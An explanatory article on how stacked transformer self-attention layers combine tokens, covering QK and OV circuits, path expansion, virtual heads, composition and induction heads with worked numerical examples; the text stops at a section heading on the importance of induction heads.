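# How stacked self-attention layers combine tokens, and what attention weights can tell us about influence

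## What does a single attention layer do with pairs of tokens?

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text, and passes information directly between any two places in it, however far apart. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and it has since become the standard design for language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its self-attention layers move the information. For each pair of places, a self-attention layer computes an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much information the first place takes from the second. Large models stack many such layers; OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96.

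Researchers disagree about whether attention weights show which words influenced a model's output. The weights are easy to extract and draw, which makes it tempting to read them that way. Vaswani and colleagues already suggested that self-attention might make models more interpretable, and they printed examples in which the weights seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, dates the first published objections to 2019, when critics questioned whether attention suffices to explain what happens inside a model. Judging the dispute requires knowing what a single layer computes, which can be written in a few lines of algebra.

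### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. These come from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of tokens. The model has learned a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary, and it then looks up the embedding of every token in the text. Each embedding has 512 numbers in the original transformer and 12,288 in GPT-3.

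From here on the model works with one vector per position, a position being a token's place in the sequence. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. Each layer computes an update to this vector and adds it to what was there before:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \text{update}_i$$

The first term on the right is the skip connection: the old vector bypasses the layer and arrives on the other side unchanged. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running sum at a position the name residual stream. After any number of layers, the stream at a position equals the original embedding plus everything that the layers have added. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative, but if none does, the contribution stays. (A few recent designs replace the plain sum with a weighted combination of earlier states, as *Delta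 Attention Residuals* (2026) describes.)

Without a mask or any signal of position, self-attention ignores word order. Shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way, so each word gets the same output in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a vector of sines and cosines to each embedding to encode its position. Many newer models instead rotate the vectors they use for matching by an angle that depends on position.

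### One attention head

An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and each have their own learned matrices. The original transformer had 8 per layer and GPT-3 has 96. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices to obtain three shorter vectors:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. The queries and keys only determine which positions go together, while the values hold the content that the head will move.

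To find out how relevant position $j$ is to position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ and divides by a constant:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of components in each query and key vector. If these components were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product would have variance $d$, so vectors with more components would give larger scores. Very large scores would push nearly all the attention onto one token and leave almost no gradient for training. Dividing the dot product by $\sqrt{d}$ brings the variance back to 1.

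Boué (2025), in *Deep learning for pedestrians*, explains why a head has both queries and keys by starting with simpler schemes. A dot product of the raw vectors would give the head nothing to learn. Applying a single learned matrix to both vectors would fix that, but the score of $i$ with $j$ would always equal the score of $j$ with $i$. With two matrices, these scores can differ, so a pronoun can attend strongly to the name it stands for without the name attending to the pronoun.

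A language model that predicts the next token must not have access to the tokens that come later, or training would be trivial. The causal mask sees to this by replacing every score with $j > i$ by minus infinity. The head then applies the softmax function to each row of scores, which exponentiates them and divides by their total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so later positions receive no weight. (A masked score of 0 would still give them some weight, because the exponential of 0 is 1.) For each receiving position, the remaining weights are positive and sum to 1. The weights for all positions form the head's attention matrix $A$, with one row for each position that receives information and one column for each position that supplies it. Unlike the learned matrices, which are fixed after training, $A$ changes with the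 text.

The head now averages the values with these weights and uses a fourth learned matrix, $W_O$, to bring the result back to the full width of the residual stream. Its output at position $i$ is

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Most code concatenates the results of all heads and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own $W_O$ and adding the outputs, so the layer's update is a sum with one term per head.

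### Where a head attends and what it moves

The four matrices of a head always appear in two pairs. The query and key matrices occur only in the score, which equals $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j / \sqrt{d}$. The value and output matrices occur only in the product $W_O W_V$ in the formula for $h_i$. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where a head attends, and the OV circuit determines what the head takes from those positions and how it writes this into the stream at the receiving position.

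Either circuit can therefore be changed without affecting the other. Changing the OV circuit would leave the head's attention matrix the same, but the head would move different content between the same tokens. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which a model runs twice on the same text. The first run records the attention matrices, and the second uses them as fixed numbers, a technique called frozen attention. The attention layer then only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a linear function of its input. The nonlinearity in attention comes entirely from how the weights are computed.

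### Everything else works one position at a time

A standard transformer layer has a second component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which multiplies a vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The MLP performs much of the model's computation, and Barez and colleagues associate it with transforming features and retrieving facts. But it applies the same function to each position separately, so the vector at position 3 does not affect the MLP's output at position 2.

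The same holds for normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a workable range. In most recent large models it acts on a copy of the stream just before each attention or MLP block. Layer normalisation, the classic version, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues observe that, for a given text, one can fold nearly all of this into the neighbouring matrices, leaving one scaling factor per position. The formulas above omit normalisation for that reason. It still has an effect in a real model, because the scaling factor changes with the vector.

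If MLPs and normalisation act within a single position, then attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on this to track data through language models, and identifies hybrid models as an exception. Hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information along the sequence by compressing the preceding text into a running state. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering 59 model releases, finds that hybrids have become more common, but that the strongest open-weight models still explicitly retrieve individual tokens. The attention formula therefore still describes a central part of those models.

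### Three tokens, worked through

Take a text of three tokens and a layer with one head, and leave out the MLP and normalisation. Suppose the head's attention matrix, $A^{(1)}$ for the first layer, is this:

| Receiving position | From position 1 | From position 2 | From position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The causal mask produces the zeros in the upper right. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 whatever its score. For position 3, scores of 0, 1.79 and 1.10 would produce the row shown. Their exponentials are about 1, 6 and 3, and dividing each by the total of 10 gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3.

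The head's output at position 3 is then

$$h_3 = W_O\,(0.1\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2 + 0.3\,v_3)$$

and the skip connection adds the old vector, so that $x_3^{\text{new}} = x_3 + h_3$. To see the mixture in numbers, let the three starting vectors be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so that each coordinate keeps track of one token. Let the OV circuit copy vectors unchanged. The head's output at position 3 is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), and with the skip connection the new vector is (0.1, 0.6, 1.3). Position 3 still holds mostly its own token, and it now also holds a good deal of token 2 and a little of token 1. By the same steps position 2 ends up with (0.8, 1.2, 0), and position 1 with (2, 0, 0).

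A trained OV circuit copies tokens less exactly. It can move only one property of a token, such as its grammatical number, or almost nothing. The weight of 0.6 sets the share of the value at position 2 in the average, but it doesn't measure how large or useful that value is.

### In what sense the layer is pairwise

With three tokens and a causal mask, there are six scores, one for each permitted pair, including each position paired with itself. Each score is the dot product of a vector from position $i$ and a vector from position $j$, so it involves no third position. Apart from its weight, the content passed from $j$ to $i$ depends only on $x_j$. For these reasons, Boué describes a single layer as limited to relationships between two tokens. This description is exact for the scores but slightly loose for the weights, because the softmax divides by a total that includes every token in the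 row.

Xu and colleagues work out how a head's output at position $i$ changes when the vector at an earlier position $j$ changes slightly. The change can alter the value at $j$, and so the content that the head moves to $i$. It can also alter the key at $j$, which changes the score and so shifts the average towards or away from the value at $j$. Both effects are proportional to the attention weight $A_{ij}$, so if the weight is zero, a small change at $j$ does not reach $i$ through this head.

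The pairwise structure causes observable errors in small models. Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with one attention layer and no MLPs, and studied heads that attend from the current token to an earlier one and then raise the probability of certain next tokens. A head of this kind that helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Its QK circuit matches "keep" with "in" or "at", and its OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but the head cannot make the choice between "mind" and "bay" depend on which preposition came last. Elhage and colleagues found such errors frequently.

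Each vector that enters the first layer represents a single token. A second layer applies the same formula, with its own matrices, to the first layer's outputs. When it scores position 3 against position 2, it compares (0.1, 0.6, 1.3) with (0.8, 1.2, 0), and both of these vectors mix several tokens. The vector at position 2, for example, now holds two parts of token 1 to three parts of token 2. If position 3 gives position 2 a large weight in the second layer, which token does the result draw on, and how many tokens does it depend on at once?

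## How do the attention weights of successive layers multiply?

When position 3 attends to position 2 in the second layer, it takes in what the vector at position 2 contains by then, including what the first layer moved there from position 1. Substituting the formula for the first layer into the formula for the second gives the exact amounts. Boué does this for the simplest case, in which each layer has one head and there are no skip connections, MLPs or normalisation.

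### Substituting one layer into the next

Write $x_i^{(0)}$ for the embedding at position $i$, and $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ for the vectors there after one and two layers. Let $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$ stand for the OV circuits of the two heads. The second layer takes a weighted average over intermediate positions $j$:

$$x_i^{(2)} = \sum_j A^{(2)}_{ij}\, W^{(2)} x_j^{(1)}$$

The first layer produced each of the vectors on the right in the same way, by averaging over source positions $k$:

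$$x_j^{(1)} = \sum_k A^{(1)}_{jk}\, W^{(1)} x_k^{(0)}$$

Inserting this into the formula above it gives

$$x_i^{(2)} = \sum_j \sum_k A^{(2)}_{ij}\, A^{(1)}_{jk}\, W^{(2)} W^{(1)} x_k^{(0)}$$

An attention weight is a single number, so we can move it in front of the matrices. Each term of the double sum describes one route, in which the first layer moves content from $k$ to $j$ and the second layer moves it from $j$ to $i$. The weight of the route is the product of the two attention weights. Boué leaves out bias terms and applies the same head twice, so its value matrix appears squared. With two different heads, the result has the same form apart from the labels.

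Each term involves a destination, an intermediate position and a source, so Boué describes the result as a third-order interaction, compared with the pairwise interactions of a single layer. Boué adds that further layers raise the order until interactions span the whole sequence. Having three positions in each term does not necessarily mean that the output depends on three tokens jointly, because some positions can coincide and the weights themselves depend on the tokens.

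In the double sum, the intermediate position $j$ occurs only in the two attention weights. Summing over it gives an entry of a matrix product:

$$\sum_j A^{(2)}_{ij}\, A^{(1)}_{jk} = \left(A^{(2)} A^{(1)}\right)_{ik}$$

Without skip connections, two layers move content in the same proportions as a single layer whose attention matrix is the product of their two matrices, with the later layer's matrix on the left.

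### The three tokens again

Suppose that the second layer's head has this attention matrix, $A^{(2)}$:

| Receiving position | From position 1 | From position 2 | From position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Position 3 now gives most of its attention to position 2. Multiplying each of these weights by the matching first-layer weight traces the content back to its source, as the next table shows.

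| Source token | Via position 1 | Via position 2 | Via position 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.06 |

The totals (0.68, 0.26, 0.06) are the third row of $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$. In the last layer, position 3 attends mostly to position 2, but more than two thirds of the weight starts at token 1 because position 2 took 80% of its content from token 1 in the first layer. Without a skip connection, position 2 kept only 20% of its own token. Only one of the six routes ending at position 3 passes through three different positions, from 1 to 2 to 3, and it carries more weight than the other five combined.

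### Products of many attention matrices

The causal mask also limits the available routes. With two layers, content from position $k$ can reach position $i$ only through a position from $k$ to $i$, inclusive (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024, *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*). Token 1 therefore has three routes to position 3, token 2 has two, and token 3 has one.

Multiplying the attention matrices favors early tokens even if no head gives them extra weight. If every position in both layers spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions, the third row of each matrix is (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), but the third row of the product is about (0.61, 0.28, 0.11).

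The rows of any product of attention matrices sum to 1, and they become more alike as more matrices are multiplied. In the worked example, applying the same two matrices once more would raise the share of token 1 at position 3 from 68% to about 95%. Position 1 can contain only token 1, so after enough layers every position would contain almost nothing else.

In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved a version of this for models without a causal mask. If the layers have neither skip connections nor MLPs, and the weights are not too large, the vectors at all positions converge to a common vector. Multiplying by fixed matrices would typically shrink the differences between vectors by a roughly constant factor per layer. Attention shrinks them faster, because similar vectors produce similar attention rows, which mix the vectors more evenly. In the proof, the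 difference after a layer is at most a constant times the cube of the difference before it. If that constant were 1, a difference of 0.1 would fall to at most 0.001 after one layer and one billionth after two. Dong and colleagues also removed the skip connections from three trained language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, and the vectors quickly converged in all three.

### Skip connections turn the product into a sum of paths

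With skip connections, the substitution gives four terms for two layers with one head each:

$$x_i^{(2)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_k A^{(1)}_{ik} W^{(1)} x_k^{(0)} + \sum_k A^{(2)}_{ik} W^{(2)} x_k^{(0)} + \sum_k \left(A^{(2)}A^{(1)}\right)_{ik} W^{(2)} W^{(1)} x_k^{(0)}$$

Elhage and colleagues call this rewriting "path expansion". The model computes a product with one factor per layer, and multiplying it out gives a sum with one term for each path from input to output. In each layer, a path goes through either a head or the skip connection.

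In the running example, let both OV circuits copy vectors unchanged, as before. The four paths then contribute the following amounts of each token at position 3:

| Path | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip connections only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Head in layer 1 only | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Head in layer 2 only | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Both heads | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Sum | 0.88 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

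Token 1 supplies 68% of what arrives through both heads, but only 22% of the sum. The second head's own output at position 3 is the total of its two rows, (0.78, 0.96, 0.26). Token 2 contributes the most to that output, but its lead over token 1 is much smaller than the gap between the head's attention weights, which are 0.7 for token 2 and 0.1 for token 1.

Even this ranking depends on the OV circuits. If both OV circuits tripled the vectors they copy while the attention matrices stayed the same, each path through one head would count three times as much, and the path through both heads nine times as much. The sum would become (6.72, 6.24, 3.04), and token 1 would contribute most. The attention matrices alone therefore cannot determine which token contributes most to the final vector. Any method that scores input tokens by multiplying attention matrices, such as attention rollout, relies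 on some assumption about the OV circuits.

### Counting the paths

The expansion works in the same way for layers with several heads. Dong and colleagues, who derived it a few months before Elhage and colleagues, treat the skip connection as an extra head with the number 0. This head attends only to its own position and copies the vector unchanged, so both of its matrices are the identity. For $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the final vector at position $i$ is then

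$$x_i^{(L)} = \sum_{h_1, \dots, h_L} \sum_k \left(A^{(L),h_L} \cdots A^{(1),h_1}\right)_{ik}\, W^{(L),h_L} \cdots W^{(1),h_1}\, x_k^{(0)}$$

where each $h_l$ runs from 0 to $H$. Every path has its own product of attention matrices, which determines where content comes from, and its own product of OV circuits, which determines what happens to the content on the way.

Each layer offers $1+H$ choices, so $L$ layers give $(1+H)^L$ paths. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives $13^{12}$ or about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ paths. GPT-3, with 96 layers of 96 heads, has about $5 \times 10^{190}$. Each path is itself a sum over all the intermediate positions that the content could pass through.

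The number of paths that pass through exactly $l$ heads is $\binom{L}{l} H^l$. In the smallest GPT-2, one path uses only skip connections, 144 use a single head, 9,504 use two heads and 380,160 use three. Most paths use many more heads, and the average over all paths is about 11. Each head belongs to about $1.8 \times 10^{12}$ paths, so training cannot adjust one path without changing many others.

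*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) points out that with so many terms, the expansion is useful only if a few of them contribute most of the result. This may be the case because each head reads from and writes to a small part of the residual stream. In the smallest GPT-2, a head works with 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so heads in different layers can often use separate parts of it. But the 12 heads in a layer have 768 dimensions in total, enough to fill the whole stream, and Taylor acknowledges that some heads must therefore interact with those in the previous layer.

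### Frozen attention makes the output linear

The expansion also describes how a model arrives at its prediction. After the last layer, a language model multiplies the vector at the current position by an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token. At the other end, one can write the embedding of token $k$ as $W_E t_k$, where $W_E$ contains all the embeddings and $t_k$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 that selects the right one. In a model with only attention layers, each path then adds

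$$\sum_k \left(A_{\text{path}}\right)_{ik}\, W_U W_{\text{path}} W_E\, t_k$$

to the logits at position $i$, where $A_{\text{path}}$ and $W_{\text{path}}$ are the two matrix products for that path.

If the attention matrices are frozen, everything in this expression except $t_k$ is constant. The logits are then a linear function of the input tokens that splits exactly into one contribution per token. In the running example, doubling the embedding of token 2 would double its coefficient from 1.56 to 3.12 and leave those of tokens 1 and 3 unchanged. In an ordinary run, the change would also alter the scores that involve position 2, which could shift the attention weights on all three tokens.

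Taylor also expands the queries and keys into separate terms. If all heads in a layer count as one, two layers then give ten terms instead of four. The result is only approximate, because the softmax does not act on each term separately.

The matrix $W_U W_{\text{path}} W_E$ is a table with one column for every possible source token and one row for every possible next token. Each entry gives how much the source token raises or lowers the next token's logit if the path attends fully to the source. The path that uses only skip connections has the table $W_U W_E$. It moves nothing between positions, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow the current one, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a one-layer model in this form to understanding a very large linear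 regression, because the algorithm is known but too large for a person to hold in mind.

In full models, the logits remain nonlinear even when attention is frozen, because the MLPs apply a nonlinear function to their inputs. The expansion therefore stops at each MLP unless one replaces it with a linear approximation. Normalisation is a smaller problem because one can freeze its scaling factors too, but paths through different layers are scaled by different factors, which makes their importance harder to compare.

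### Virtual attention heads

A path through two heads has the same form as a path through one, with attention matrix $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and OV circuit $W^{h_2}W^{h_1}$, where $h_1$ is the earlier head and $h_2$ the later one. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. They call the link V-composition, because the later head reads the earlier head's output through its values. Three or more heads can form a chain in the same way.

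Suppose two heads in successive layers always attend to the previous token. The earlier head copies content from position 2 to position 3, and the later one copies it from position 3 to position 4. Position 4 then receives content from two tokens back, although neither head attends that far. Each head's attention matrix has a 1 just left of the diagonal in every row after the first. In the product of the two matrices, the 1s are two places left of the diagonal from the third row on.

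Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back. They suggest that virtual heads may already supply any useful information from two tokens back. Chains could also combine more abstract patterns. If one head finds the subject of a clause and another attends to the previous clause, together they can retrieve the subject of the previous clause.

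Virtual heads might also suit tasks that involve moving only a little information. An ordinary head has a full attention matrix and typically 64 or 128 dimensions for content, far more than it takes to pass on whether a text is in the past tense. The number of ordinary heads grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the number of two-head chains grows with the square of the number of layers and the number of three-head chains with the cube. A deep model therefore has many more virtual heads than ordinary ones.

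However, a chain of two heads moves no content if the earlier head writes only into directions of the residual stream that the later head's value matrix maps to zero. In that case $W^{h_2}W^{h_1}$ is zero, even though the product of their attention matrices can still have large entries.

### How much do the longer paths matter?

Elhage and colleagues found a way to measure the joint effect of all paths of a given length without listing them. Their method, published in 2021, runs the model several times on the same text:

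1. Run the model normally and save all attention matrices.
2. Run it again with the saved matrices. Save the output of each head, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Only the path without heads now reaches the logits.
3. Run it again with the saved matrices. Save the new output of each head, but add the output saved in the previous run. This lets in all paths through a single head.
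4. Repeat step 3. Each repetition lets in paths through one more head.

After each run from step 2 onwards, they recorded the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The drop in loss from one run to the next shows how much the newly admitted paths improve the predictions.

In the running example, step 2 leaves (0, 0, 1) at position 3. Step 3 adds the two single-head paths, which gives (0.2, 1.3, 1.5). One repetition then adds the path through both heads and restores the full vector, (0.88, 1.56, 1.56). A 12-layer model has trillions of paths but needs only 14 runs.

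Elhage and colleagues applied this to a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. In their ablation, paths through two heads had only a small marginal effect on the loss, so they advised concentrating on single heads in such models, especially those in the second layer. They expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models. They later found that a software bug had affected the paper's diagram of how strongly the heads compose. The corrected diagram shows more composition. The bug did not affect the ablation or any other result.

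In another test that year, Dong and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers to memorise random labels, sort letters or find the outline of a set of points. They then made predictions using only random samples of paths of a given length from each trained model. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 80%, 60% and 65% on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. Dong and colleagues concluded that transformers rely almost exclusively on short paths, but the test doesn't support so strong a claim. A model with six layers of two heads has 12 paths through one head and 240 through four, so a sample of a given size covers a much smaller share of the four-head paths. Long paths could also make useful corrections to the short ones without being able to solve a task alone.

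Later work found cases in which V-composition clearly matters. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a model with two layers of one head each on sequences in which one name occurs twice and another once, and the model had to give the name that occurs once. Adhikari then subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the second head's values, leaving its queries and keys unchanged. This removes exactly the path through both heads, and accuracy fell by about 93%. The two-layer model relied on this path even though the task does not require it, since a model with a single layer of two heads solved the task perfectly.

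The smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on ordinary text, also uses V-composition for a task of this kind. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that some of its heads detect the repeated name and that later heads use this signal to keep the model from copying that name. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the connection in the model's weights. They began with a score that Elhage and colleagues had introduced:

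$$\frac{\lVert W^{h_2} W^{h_1} \rVert}{\lVert W^{h_2} \rVert\, \lVert W^{h_1} \rVert}$$

The bars denote the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero if the later head uses none of what the earlier one writes. On whole heads, the score was too noisy to be useful, because pairs known to work together did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

Merullo and colleagues then split each head's matrix into 64 components, each of which reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another, and this made the connection stand out. A head that detects repeated names passed its signal on mainly through two of its 64 components. By adding or removing this signal at one of the names, the researchers could control which name a later head avoided. Random heads and other components did not have the same effect. The result shows that the model uses this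 virtual head, but not how much all virtual heads together contribute to its predictions on ordinary text.

For large language models, the total across paths remains unclear. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks the weights of a small language model into simpler components, but does not yet study how these combine across attention layers to form something like virtual heads. It found that components of the value matrices are not confined to particular heads, so counting paths head by head may split up something the model uses as a unit.

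Path expansion treats the attention matrices as fixed, and the ablation of longer paths reuses the matrices from a normal run. But the first layer's output also enters the second layer's queries and keys, and so helps determine $A^{(2)}$. Elhage and colleagues call these effects Q-composition and K-composition, and stress that their ablation measures neither. A first-layer head can therefore contribute almost nothing through virtual heads and still determine where the second layer attends.

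## How does an earlier layer change where a later layer looks?

In the running example, a second-layer head that scores position 3 against position 2 compares (0.1, 0.6, 1.3) with (0.8, 1.2, 0). These vectors already include content that the first layer moved from other tokens, so the score can depend on those tokens too.

### Expanding one attention score

Take a second-layer head that compares vectors by a plain dot product, which is simpler than what a trained head does. Its score for position 3 with position 2 is

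$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 1.2 + 1.3 \times 0 = 0.80$$

The embeddings of tokens 3 and 2 have a dot product of 0, so the same head in the first layer would have given this pair a score of 0. To find where the 0.80 comes from, split each vector into the token's own embedding and what the first head added. Position 3 holds (0, 0, 1) plus (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), and position 2 holds (0, 1, 0) plus (0.8, 0.2, 0). Multiplying out gives four terms:

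| Query side (position 3) | Key side (position 2) | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Own token | Own token | 0 |
| Added by the first head | Own token | 0.60 |
| Own token | Added by the first head | 0 |
| Added by the first head | Added by the first head | 0.20 |

Most of the score arises because the first layer moved much of token 2's content to position 3, where it matches token 2 itself. This is Q-composition, in which the later head reads the earlier head's output through its queries. In K-composition, the later head reads that output through its keys. The last row of the table involves both kinds of composition.

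With $H$ heads in the first layer, each side of the score has $1+H$ parts, one for the skip connection and one for each head. Number the skip connection 0, as before, and write $W_{QK}$ for the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ of the second-layer head. The score is then

$$s^{(2)}_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{a=0}^{H} \sum_{b=0}^{H} \sum_{k} \sum_{m} A^{a}_{ik}\, A^{b}_{jm}\; x_k^\top (W^{a})^\top\, W_{QK}\, W^{b} x_m$$

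where $A^a$ and $W^a$ belong to the first-layer head on the query side, $A^b$ and $W^b$ to the one on the key side, and $x_k$ and $x_m$ are embeddings. There are $(1+H)^2$ combinations of $a$ and $b$, or 169 for a second-layer head in the smallest GPT-2. A head in its twelfth layer has $13^{11}$ paths on each side and so about $3 \times 10^{24}$ combinations, even without the MLPs. For large models, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, therefore split scores by interpretable features instead of by paths.

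Each term can involve four positions: the destination $i$, the source $j$, a position $k$ that $i$ attended to in the first layer, and a position $m$ that $j$ attended to. If both sides go through a first-layer head, the term compares the token at $k$ with the token at $m$, and the tokens at $i$ and $j$ affect it only through the first layer's attention weights. So one position can attend strongly to another because of a match between tokens at two other positions.

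With the scaling factors from normalisation fixed, the expansion is exact for the score, but it doesn't apply to the attention weight. The softmax exponentiates the score, so terms that add in the score multiply in the weight. A term of 2 multiplies the source's weight relative to other sources' weights by about 7.4, whatever the remaining terms are, so one can't assign each term a fixed share of the weight.

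### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models without MLPs use composition mainly to build what they named induction heads. If a text contains "A B" and A then occurs again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. For example, once "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a Harry Potter novel, the model is more likely to predict "Dursley" after "Mrs".

In the sequence A B C A, with a special marker at the start, a first-layer head called the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. It copies the token there into a part of the residual stream separate from the current position's own embedding. The vector at B then contains both B and a record that A came before it.

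In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at the final A from that token's own embedding, which arrives through the skip connection. It computes its keys only from the part of the stream that the previous-token head wrote. The query for A therefore matches the key at B. Suppose that a match gives a score of 5 and everything else a score of 0:

| Position | Token | Copied from the previous position | Score with the final A | Attention weight |
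|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start marker | Start marker | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | A | Start marker | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The OV circuit then copies B's embedding to the final position and raises the logit for B. The head does not rely on which tokens usually follow A, so it also works on text absent from the training data. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the token that came next in the pattern.

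The induction head puts 97% of its attention weight on B and less than 1% on the earlier A. But if we replace that earlier A with another token, D, no key matches the query, so all five scores are 0 and the weight on B falls to 20%. The previous-token head's map does connect B with the earlier A, but in every text this head has each token attend to the one before it, so its map doesn't indicate that this particular link mattered.

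A single ordinary layer cannot make this match, because each of its scores compares only the tokens at two positions. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested whether the shifted key is what's missing by changing the architecture so that each head could blend a position's key with the key of the position before it. One-layer models then became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens, which they had barely done before.

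Xu and colleagues made a similar change, called KV shifting attention, that lets both keys and values draw on the previous position. On random sequences that obey the induction rule, one layer with this change learned the task perfectly and faster than two ordinary layers, while one ordinary layer did poorly. The ordinary two-layer arrangement also takes up space in the residual stream, since the vector at B must hold A even if A is useless for predicting what follows B. When Xu and colleagues reduced the vectors to 8 dimensions, the ordinary two-layer model learned very poorly.

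The two kinds of head appear together in training. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) tracks every head in a model that learns to find a match and copy what follows it. The loss dropped at around step 200, as the first-layer heads specialised in attending to the previous token and the second-layer heads specialised in induction.

### Variants that use the query side

The basic induction head involves three positions: the earlier A, the B after it and the final A. Some two-layer models also have a first-layer head that attends further back than the previous token. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this allows longer matches. In "X A B … X A", one first-layer head can bring the second X to the final A, while another brings the first X to B, two positions later. The induction head can then match the two Xs, using four positions in total. This helps it choose between several earlier occurrences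 of A.

*Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) measured a four-position term of this kind in masked diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. Every masked position starts with the same embedding, so it has no token of its own to match. An earlier head must bring in a neighbouring token, and another copy of that token must reach the key at the source.

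Catruna and Radoi trained six such models with two or three attention layers and no MLPs, and split the scores of their induction heads into terms. The term in which the same type of earlier head supplied both the query and the key contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, while every other term contributed less than 2.4. After the softmax, a contribution of 2.7 multiplies the relative weight of the source by about 15, and a contribution of 8.3 multiplies it by about 4,000.

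They also checked that the models use these matches. In one test, the token to the left of the mask matched an earlier passage that supported answer A, while the token to the right matched a passage that supported answer B. The models gave the two answers almost equal probability. Removing the first-layer head that reads the left neighbour shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the one that reads the right neighbour shifted it towards A. These experiments used small models and random tokens, so they don't show how often large models rely on four-position matches in ordinary text.

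Olsson and colleagues found evidence of another variant in GPT-2, which adds position vectors to its embeddings. An earlier head attends from the current A to the previous A and copies that token's position. The induction head then uses Q-composition to shift this position forward by one and attends to the token there, B. The basic version also attends to B, but in this variant the earlier layer changes the query instead of the key at B.

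### How much do induction heads matter?

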